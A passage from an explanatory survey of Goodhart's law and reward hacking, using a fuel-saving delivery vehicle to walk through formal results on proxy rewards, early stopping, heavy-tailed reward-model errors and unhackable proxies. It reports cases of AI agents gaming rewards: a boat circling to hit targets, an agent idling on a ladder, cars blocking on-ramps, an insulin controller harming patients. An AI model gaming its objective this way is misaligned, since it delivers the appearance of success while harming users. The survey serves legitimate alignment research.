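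We can then measure how far a proxy differs from the true objective by the angle between their directions, ignoring any part of a reward that makes no difference within the shape. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping changes only the part we ignore, which also explains why it doesn't change which policy is best.

If a vehicle can only drive to the customer or park, its possible policies form a line between those two options. The proxy favours driving when the weight on fuel saving is below a threshold, and parking when it is above. Training on the proxy therefore either helps throughout or hurts throughout. It can help first and hurt later only if the policy can vary in at least two ways.

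Suppose a policy can save fuel by driving more smoothly or by skipping deliveries. Compared with the untrained policy, it can add at most 1 unit of smoothness and 3 units of skipping, in arbitrary units. Each unit of smoothness adds 2 points to both the proxy and the true objective. Each unit of skipping takes 1 point from the true objective but adds 1 point to the proxy, because the fuel weight is too high and the reward for saving fuel outweighs the lost reward for arrival.

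Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows the path that raises the proxy fastest. In this example, that path adds two units of smoothness for every unit of skipping until smoothness reaches its limit. After that, only skipping can raise the proxy.

| Point on the path | Smoothness | Skipping | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothness reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
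| End of training | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The true objective rises until the path meets the boundary, then falls until the policy is worse than the untrained one.

This happens because the proxy and the true objective are about 53° apart, while the proxy is about 27° from the line perpendicular to the boundary. The true objective can fall along a boundary only if the first angle is larger than the second, so if the proxy and the true objective had been 20° apart, the true objective would have kept rising along the same boundary. In a larger problem, the path meets one boundary after another, and the true objective may start to fall at any of them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each new stretch of the steepest path gains no more proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, which makes a turn that lowers the true objective more likely as training goes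 on.

They also assume that the proxy starts out less than 90° from the true objective. A fuel weight high enough to break that condition would make the proxy harmful from the first step, with no early improvement to mislead anyone. They expect real training to follow the steepest path only approximately. It can depart from that path as it did in the earlier example, where the pressure on the beginner to improve faded as it set out less often.

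### How often it happened, and the cost of stopping early

To see how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues sampled four kinds of small decision problem:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, where the agent could move or wait
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where an agent next to the cliff had a 50% chance of slipping
- problems with 2 to 512 states and random transitions
- branching trees with 2 to 9 levels

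For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew a true reward and another reward at random, then mixed the two in ten different proportions to make proxies. They computed the policies exactly instead of training neural networks, and controlled how hard they optimised by setting how random the policy had to be. The true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Most of the falls were small, measured as the highest true return reached along the way minus the true return at full optimisation.

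Mixing the two rewards resembles adding a fuel term to a goal term at increasing weights. But the second reward was random, and in most of the problems it penalized the agent based on the state it entered. Waiting on a square was therefore penalized as much as moving onto it, whereas a parked vehicle uses no fuel. The 19.3% figure shows that the effect is common among random proxies, but it is not an estimate of how often fuel terms go wrong.

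In follow-up tests, proxies at a wider angle from the true reward led to larger and earlier falls, as expected from the geometry, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the fall. Agents that discounted the future more heavily had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no measurable difference.

The geometry also yields a rule for stopping in time. The designer doesn't know the true objective but has to supply an upper limit θ on its angle from the proxy. Training stops as soon as the next stretch would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than

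sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a cut-off, because below that rate some objective within the permitted angle would get worse. In the example of the skipped deliveries, the proxy's length is √5 (about 2.24), so an angle limit of 54° gives a cut-off of about 1.8 points per unit of distance. The proxy gains 2.24 points per unit on the first stretch and only 1 on the second, so training stops at the bend, where the true objective is highest.

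The rule allows for the worst case, so stopping at the bend would have given up half of the 5 points available if the engineers had wanted exactly what the proxy rewarded. In the experiments, the rule prevented a fall in true reward in every case but also gave up a good deal of that reward. The average loss was about 10% in the random problems, 20% in the trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random problems was close to zero, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss there. In the cliff grids, the typical case lost over 40%.

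If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Computing occupancy measures also takes a lot of computation in large problems. Karwowski and colleagues outline a less wasteful procedure for designers who can, with some effort, evaluate the true objective. Whenever the rule would stop training, the designer uses that evaluation to correct the proxy and narrow the angle, then continues training. For the vehicle, this could mean checking actual deliveries when further fuel savings become hard to find.

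### Rare but very large errors

In the geometric account, performance on the goal can fall even when the fuel meter is exact. Researchers have also studied proxies that equal the goal plus an error, and found that the outcome depends largely on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

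*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies Goodhart's law to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually also penalize the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, hoping that the reward model stays accurate close to that behaviour. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

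When the reward is heavy-tailed, a penalty on divergence from the original policy can fail to prevent extreme outputs. Suppose a policy raises its average reward by 10 points by producing outputs worth more than *t* points with probability 10/*t*. If the original policy produced such outputs with probability 1/*t*³, the divergence is about 0.15 at *t* = 1,000 and about 0.0003 at *t* = 1,000,000, so the penalty shrinks as the outputs become rarer and more extreme. If the original probability had fallen exponentially, as e^−*t*, the divergence would have been about 10 at both values of *t*.

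Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward while barely diverging from the original model. Because these policies differ so little from the original, their true usefulness hardly changes if it is light-tailed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it means only that optimisation ends up no better than doing nothing. When errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty on divergence. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post about a similar model, advises against optimising too hard when errors are heavy-tailed and recommends going "full speed ahead" when they are light-tailed.

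To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. They didn't search all possible sequences, so heavier tails could still exist.

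The advice for light-tailed errors depends heavily on the error being independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which usefulness is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when usefulness lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed, and the proxy is right on average at every level of usefulness. But the very highest scores come from mediocre outputs with large errors, so under strong optimisation average usefulness returns to zero.

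A reward for kilometres per litre can produce rare, enormous values if meter errors sometimes bring the measured fuel close to zero. The chance of a reward above *x* then falls only in proportion to 1/*x*. Setting a minimum for the fuel reading removes this problem. A plain charge for fuel burnt avoids it because a vehicle can't burn a negative amount of fuel. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding a reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can distort the reward in other ways, as when a share-trading program earns no more for a huge profit than for a moderate one. A bound also doesn't protect against parking, which earns the highest possible score under a fuel charge.

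### Strong, weak and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and define four outcomes by what happens as the proxy score rises without limit:

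- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal approaches its minimum.

The noisy fuel meter is an example of the benign case. If goal and error are independent, normal and equally variable, the overall correlation between goal and proxy is about 0.71. Among options whose proxy is at least seven standard deviations above average, that correlation is only about 0.14. These options are still far better than average, because half of their apparent advantage is real.

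For jointly normal goals and errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that among options scoring above a high cut-off, the expected goal value is roughly the cut-off multiplied by

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive when large errors tend to accompany good outcomes. With *a* = *b* and *c* = 0, this is one half, as in Gao and colleagues' formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees that the multiplier is positive. Without that condition it can be negative, but only if the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal to begin with. A normal model can therefore describe a helpful proxy or a harmful one, but never a proxy that helps first and hurts later.

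In their example of the strong case, large errors come with poor outcomes. The goal value averages 1 overall and can't go below zero, and the error follows a power law. Among options that score above 100, the expected goal value is about 0.0001 if the density of the errors falls as 1/*x*³ and about 0.000001 if it falls as 1/*x*⁴. Lighter tails therefore make the outcome worse, which is the opposite of what happens when errors are independent of the goal. This shows that how the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how large it gets.

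### Is the law more than a slogan?

The slogan about measures and targets leaves out how hard anyone optimises and what kind of error the measure has. A fair criticism is that it can seem compatible with anything, since it can describe harmful, useless and harmless optimisation. The formal versions of Goodhart's law make more specific claims.

| Version | When it predicts harm or wasted effort | When it predicts neither | Applies to an exact fuel charge? |
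|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Never, though gains are smaller than they look | Always | No, it needs a noisy reading |
| Geometry of policies | When training turns along a boundary and the proxy is too far from the goal | When the angle between proxy and goal is small enough at every boundary | Yes |
| Independent heavy-tailed error | When the goal has much lighter tails than the error | When the error is light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit | No, it needs an estimated, learned or ratio reward |
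| Error that depends on the goal | When the largest errors come with poor outcomes | When both are jointly normal and the goal varies more | Only if we count the fuel term itself as the error |

Researchers have also tested some of these predictions. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They generated *n* answers to each prompt and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest. Based on runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, they proposed that the true score follows *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model, so the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. They later ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and the formula held.

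Their result also shows a limit of the theory about tails. If the errors had been light-tailed and independent, the true score should not have fallen, and the open reward models looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors were probably not independent, and that high-error answers tend to have features people dislike. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, its authors explain that they assumed independence in order to study regressional Goodhart. They left aside cases where pursuing one goal takes resources from another, which earlier theorems cover.

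A fuel term penalizes every trip to a customer, because driving there always burns fuel, so its conflict with the goal is mainly systematic rather than random. The extremal variant and the geometric account fit it best, and both apply even when the fuel meter is perfect and the reward is written by hand. The causal variant doesn't need noise either, only a way to save fuel without changing the driving. Regressional effects arise when the meter is noisy or a learned model estimates consumption, and adversarial effects arise when a person or the training process can exploit the meter.

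A vehicle that stays parked to save fuel is a mild failure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than a policy could achieve without knowing either its surroundings or the goal. A parked vehicle does about as well as such a policy. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes becomes catastrophic only if it is highly capable, and limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. For a fuel charge to cause harm on that scale, the policy would have to find something that burns less fuel than parking. Preventing other vehicles from running would be one example, if the charge included their fuel.

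## When a proxy can stand in for the goal: what has been proved

Suppose the delivery company is about to lose the system that confirms deliveries and will then be able to measure only fuel use. Its engineers need to know when lower fuel use still guarantees something about the deliveries. Some theorems give conditions under which maximising a proxy must do harm, and others give conditions under which it can't.

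### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer whose true utility depends on several features of the world, but whose proxy objective includes only some of them. Each feature is a number, and more of it is always better. For the delivery company, the features might be fuel saved, punctuality and the condition of the parcels. Increasing any feature uses resources, and total resource use can't exceed a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value.

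They prove that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the proxy is fuel saving and punctuality in the final state is still above its minimum. The company could then run a slightly less punctual service and use the freed resources to save more fuel. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been the proxy's maximum.

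This result doesn't apply to a fuel term that breaks either of two assumptions in the proof. The first is that giving up some of a missing feature always makes it possible to get more of the proxy. This is false for the refrigerated van in the worked example, which used less fuel on a short delivery than it did standing in the depot. The second is that the proxy keeps rising as the machine saves more fuel. A penalty that applies only above a fuel budget stops rewarding savings once the machine is within budget, so it doesn't drive any feature to its minimum.

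Leaving a feature at its floor may matter little compared with what the proxy gains, but it does harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example. A system recommends content to users, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. True utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Proxies built from every other pair of features also led to a loss in the end.

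Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness to say when such a loss is certain. Roughly, it means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below that level, provided that a feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough. If it doesn't hold, they can construct a proxy for which the guarantee fails.

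### When the omission does harm

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. The argument uses an example with two features, *x* and *y*, each with a floor of zero. The cost limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neth calls the features happiness and beauty, but *x* could equally be fuel economy and *y* punctuality. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64.

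Optimising a proxy that counts only *x* pushes *y* down to zero. The cost limit then allows 2^*x* to reach 19, so *x* and true utility both end at about 4.25. This is a loss for a company that started at (3, 3), where true utility was 6, but a gain for one that started at (2, 2), where it was 4.

Compactness holds for both companies, so it doesn't explain why one loses and the other gains. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floor on *y* is low enough, and zero is too high for the company at (2, 2). By the same arithmetic, maximising *x* would leave that company worse off only if *y* could fall below about −0.26.

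Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility that has a lower limit. If the most the delivery company can lose on a bad day is its contracts, the theorem doesn't apply, although a parked fleet is still a failure. Neth illustrates this by passing *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. This keeps the states in the same order, so the company at (3, 3) still ends up worse off, but compactness no longer holds.

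Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its floor now, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy can't give the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, the outcome must be worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the company starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because 4.25 is the most the company can have with *y* at zero.

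A company that can measure only its fuel use can still judge fairly easily whether Actual Balance holds. If its present service is better than any outcome with no deliveries, however much fuel that would save, then saving as much fuel as possible will leave it worse off. The engineers don't have to say how much better, because Neth proves that Actual Balance still holds under any rescaling of utility that keeps the order of the states, whereas compactness depends on more than the order.

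Neither condition determines how soon the harm comes, so true utility could rise for a long time first or fall from the first step. Neth also suggests measuring the final loss against two baselines, the best state and the starting state. In the example, maximising *x* leaves the company about 2.40 points below the best state, so a way of measuring and maximising true utility would be worth up to that much to the company. Relative to its starting state, a company that starts at (3, 3) loses about 1.75 points, and one that starts at (2, 2) gains about 0.25.

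### Keeping an incomplete proxy useful

The most direct remedy is to hold fixed the features missing from the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy gives the remaining features the same value as the designer does, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. This supports the idea that a planner can safely rank routes by fuel use if it is separately restricted to routes that end at the customer's door. The restriction must also cover everything else that matters, because a planner that has to reach the door may still save fuel by arriving late or carrying half the parcels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that protecting a large and partly unknown set of features will remain hard.

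Designers can also change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. Suppose a company in Neth's example starts at (1, 4), with a true utility of 5. At that point *x* is eight times as sensitive as *y*, so *x* is a good proxy. The company can first use its spare resources to raise *x* to 2, which brings true utility to 6. It can then trade *y* for *x* until both are about 3.32, where true utility is highest. If it keeps maximising *x* after that, true utility falls to 4.25, which is lower than at the start.

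Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features raises true utility for small enough changes, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If it can waste them, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee, because it might destroy much of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. They also prove that combining the two remedies, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and everything else is held fixed, leads to the best state.

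Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires measuring true utility, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding approach, similar to the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, is to stop optimizing the proxy when true utility starts to fall. The designer then needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Complaints about missing parcels may arrive weeks after a change to the fuel term, and a snowstorm could cause the same complaints.

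### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter requirement is that a gain in the proxy never comes with a loss in the true objective, whatever path training takes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the return on one reward and lowers the return on the other, and unhackable if no switch does this. A switch that leaves either return unchanged doesn't make the rewards hackable.

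"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" introduces the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a designer can omit things that together matter less than any single thing in the proxy. By this rule, a designer can leave a small penalty for fuel use out of a reward for arriving, but can't leave arrival out of a reward for saving fuel.

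In the delivery vehicle example, whether the proxy can stand in for the goal depends largely on which policies are available. Suppose the true return is 100 points for arriving minus 1 point per unit of fuel.

| Policy | Fuel-only proxy | Arrival-only proxy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −20 | 100 | 80 |
| Long route | −30 | 100 | 70 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel-only proxy is hackable because parking scores best on it and worst on the true return. If the engineers make parking impossible, only the two routes remain, and the fuel-only proxy ranks them correctly. The arrival-only proxy is unhackable for all three policies because it never reverses a true preference, although it scores the two routes equally.

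Even the arrival-only proxy becomes hackable if the vehicle can choose among its options at random. A policy that takes the short route 95% of the time and parks otherwise scores 95 on arrivals and has a true return of 76. The long route scores higher on arrivals, at 100, but its true return is only 70.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of policies that includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because, if the rewards point in different directions in the space of occupancy measures, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. That step is available when the policy can move a little in every possible direction.

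Restricting training to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. The proof gradually rotates the true reward towards one that reverses some preference between policies. Before any preference reverses, two policies must tie, and the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

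*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that proof, which requires that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if the vehicle can only drive or park. A proxy then ranks driving and parking correctly, ranks them in reverse or treats them as equal, and only a proxy that ranks them correctly is useful.

However, hackability is a weak warning. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. The definition also ignores the size of the loss. A reward for arrivals is hackable because of the coin-tossing policy, but choosing the long route over that policy loses only 6 points. The fuel-only proxy is hackable in the same formal sense, but maximising it means the company makes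 no deliveries.

A guarantee for fewer policies may be more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This is the comparison an engineer needs when deciding whether to replace an old controller with a new one, but the guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

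A planner can go wrong even with the correct reward if its model of the world is wrong. Suppose the delivery vehicle's map shows a closed bridge as open. The planner may then rank a route across the bridge above a longer one that would have reached the customer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable when it reverses the true order of two policies in this way. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or makes them all equal. In contrast to the result for rewards, restricting the planner to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful, unexploitable model exists. But the paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

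### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Engineers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with the goal in behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. It starts from a base policy, such as human driving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation *r* over the states and actions that this policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

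In one simulation, a few driverless cars influence traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive as usual. But the driverless cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while the cars behind the blockage stood still.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a new policy gains over the base policy:

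true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the old one. It is the ratio of the new share of time in each state and action to the old share, averaged over the new policy's time, minus 1. If the proxy gain is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen.

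Suppose the delivery fleet drives smoothly 49% of the time, drives roughly 49% of the time and is parked for the other 2%. A smooth step burns 1 unit of fuel and earns a true reward of 10, a rough step burns 2 units and earns 5, and a parked step burns no fuel and earns 0. The correlation between saving fuel and true reward is then about 0.69. The table applies the test to three new policies.

| New policy (smooth / rough / parked) | Proxy gain | Gain needed to pass | Change in true reward per step |
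|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 28% / 2% | 0.39 | 0.31 | +1.05 |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.60 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 2.73 | 5.03 | −7.35 |

All three policies save fuel, but only the smoother driving passes. The permanently parked fleet saves by far the most fuel, but it fails because it is parked fifty times as much as the old fleet was. Failing doesn't prove a policy is harmful, since the formula gives only a lower limit.

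After the company loses its delivery records, it can still calculate the proxy gain and the distance from the old behaviour. It needs delivery data only to measure the correlation, which it can do beforehand. But that correlation must still hold later. If customers move or the roads change, the same behaviour may earn a different true reward, and the company could not detect this from the fuel figures.

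The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never did. If the old fleet never parked during working hours, its records contain no evidence about doing so. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the true reward for such parking could then be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. The paper also calculates the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, and trains the policy against it. Its guarantee becomes positive at the same point as the one from Laidlaw and colleagues, so both give positive guarantees for the same policies, but its guaranteed gain is larger. For the smoother drivers, the gain is about 0.41 points per step, compared with 0.33.

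One of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the case of a fuel-saving term that has replaced its goal. A simulated controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, but the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true score from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000. Adding a penalty on χ² raised the true score to −47,600, not far below the −43,400 from training on the true reward.

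They also tried the more common penalty on changes in the policy's action probabilities. In the insulin task, even the best version did no better than the base policy. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, keeping its actions close to normal, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a vehicle could press the accelerator a little less at every step and stop short of the customer, which a penalty on changes in the states it reaches would detect.

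The experiments covered five tasks. The two penalties differ in four of them, and penalising occupancy beat penalising actions in all four. But the reported scores use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and engineers without a goal signal couldn't choose it that way. The theory suggests a strength based on *r*, and the χ² penalty worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

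### Paying for the means

Some proxies reward steps toward the goal, as the one for the circling bicycle did. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, explain that their learner had to both keep its balance and reach a particular place.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the trained boat turned in a wide circle in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

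It might seem that a designer could avoid this by paying much more for the goal than for the steps towards it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this may not be enough. Their example has three states:

- The common state earns nothing. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and reaches the intermediate state.
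- The intermediate state costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal earns *M* points, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move on. A full cycle takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns *M* − 1 points. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent earns 19 points in an average of 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

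Now suppose that the proxy pays *p* points for each step in the intermediate state, while still paying *M* for the goal. A full cycle earns *M* + *p*. If the agent stays in the intermediate state for the same number of steps, it earns *p*(1/ε + 2). Staying is therefore better whenever

*p* > *M*ε/(1 + ε)

For *M* = 20, the threshold is 1.25 points when ε is 1/15 and about 0.2 when ε is 1/100. At the smaller ε, a payment worth 1% of the goal reward is enough to stop the agent from ever reaching the goal. Raising *M* doesn't help if the designer raises *p* in proportion, because the ratio of the threshold to *M* depends only on ε.

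Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that mix up reward and value. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, compared with the long-run average. The intermediate state has a negative reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. A proxy with degree of conflation β is equivalent to a reward made of (1 − β) parts true reward and β parts value. However small β is, the agent that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), covers every case with ε below β/3 and *M* above 9/β². For β = 0.1, that means an ε below 1/30 and a goal reward above 900, although smaller rewards may also be enough.

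This kind of proxy can arise without a designer choosing it. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. When someone prefers the piece that ends one step from the goal, they do so because of what they expect to happen next, but the usual method attributes the choice to immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps based on what they expect to follow, the method learns the value function itself. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the resulting agent stays in the intermediate state for any *M* above about 1.08.

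Potential-based shaping can use the same values harmlessly, because it rewards changes in value rather than rewarding the value itself at every step.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise where two conditions hold:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but earn well below the average reward.

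The theorem covers only the three-state example, so these conditions are a diagnosis that has not been proved in general. They do fit a case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained on a reward learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ended the game and all further reward, but an agent could stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The trained agent stayed there, where the learned reward was high.

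*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which described the original experiment, reports that reward hacking persisted only when the researchers froze the human feedback and kept training on the learned reward. While people kept comparing new clips, the exploits didn't last. The agent on the ladder was therefore trained without further checks against the goal, much like a vehicle whose engineers keep training it but stop checking its deliveries.

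### A reward for fuel in the tank

A delivery vehicle needs fuel to make future deliveries, so a designer might reward it for keeping some in the tank. Suppose each delivery earns 100 points and empties the tank. The vehicle then queues at a shared pump, with a 1 in 60 chance of getting fuel at each step. Once its tank is full, it can deliver in one step or wait. Waiting earns no delivery points and incurs a one-point parking fee.

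This is the three-state example with *M* = 100 and ε = 1/60. If the proxy replaces the parking fee with a payment of more than about 1.64 points per step for a full tank, the best policy is to keep the tank full and never deliver. For a 60-unit tank, that is less than 0.03 points per unit. The threshold is close to the fuel weight of 1.67 that kept the vehicle parked on a 60-step trip without discounting, because in both cases 100 points have to outweigh a small amount counted at each of about 60 steps.

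A payment for fuel in the tank looks milder than a charge for burning it, but over a long enough time it has the same effect. Suppose the vehicle receives *v* points at the end of every step for each unit left in the tank. It can't refuel, and the payments continue after a delivery. Burning a unit then means losing *v* points at that step and at every later one. With discounting, those losses add up to

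*v*/(1 − γ)

as of the step when the vehicle burns the unit. The payment therefore acts exactly like a fuel charge of that weight. At γ = 0.95 the charge is 20 times the payment, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times the payment. A 20-step delivery stops being worthwhile at γ = 0.95 when *v* exceeds about 0.14, and a 60-step delivery when it exceeds about 0.012. If the episode ended at the door, the vehicle would also lose the future payments for its leftover fuel, so even smaller payments would keep it in the depot.

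Once the engineers remove the 100 points for delivery, any positive reward for a full tank makes waiting the best policy. A different reward could keep the vehicle working. In the three-state example, suppose the agent can't stay in the intermediate state and has to go on to the goal. A reward in the intermediate state then encourages the agent to complete the cycle, even if there is no reward at the goal, because it has to pass through the goal before it can collect the reward again.

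For the vehicle, this could be a reward for entering a one-way street that leads only to the customer's door. A reward for each refuelling is closer to a fuel term, and the vehicle would have to use up its fuel before it could earn the reward again. But it could use up the fuel on the ring road, so the reward still wouldn't get the parcels delivered.

### What engineers can still check

Some of these conditions depend on true utility in states nobody has observed, while others can be checked with only old records or knowledge of the roads and the machine.

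| Condition | What follows | Can engineers check it without measuring the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything missing from the proxy stays fixed (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Gains in the proxy are true gains, if it values the other features correctly | Only if they can observe the missing features or the design holds them fixed, as when every permitted route ends at the door |
| Compactness, with a low enough floor (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Maximising the proxy eventually does as much harm as the floor allows | No, because it depends on true utility across all states |
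| Actual Balance (Neth) | Maximising the proxy ends in a loss compared with the start | Largely, because a judgement made in advance is enough, but it doesn't show when the harm begins |
| The proxy is unhackable on the available policies (Skalse and colleagues) | A gain in the proxy never lowers the true return | No, unless they have already ranked a short, fixed list of policies |
| The proxy gain is large enough for the distance from the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The new policy earns more true reward than the old one | Yes, if they measured the correlation beforehand and it still holds |
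| The agent can't collect the payment for a means again without reaching the goal (the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, without the option to stay) | The payment keeps the agent pursuing the goal | Yes, if they know how the environment works |

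## Experiments with simulated vehicles and walking robots

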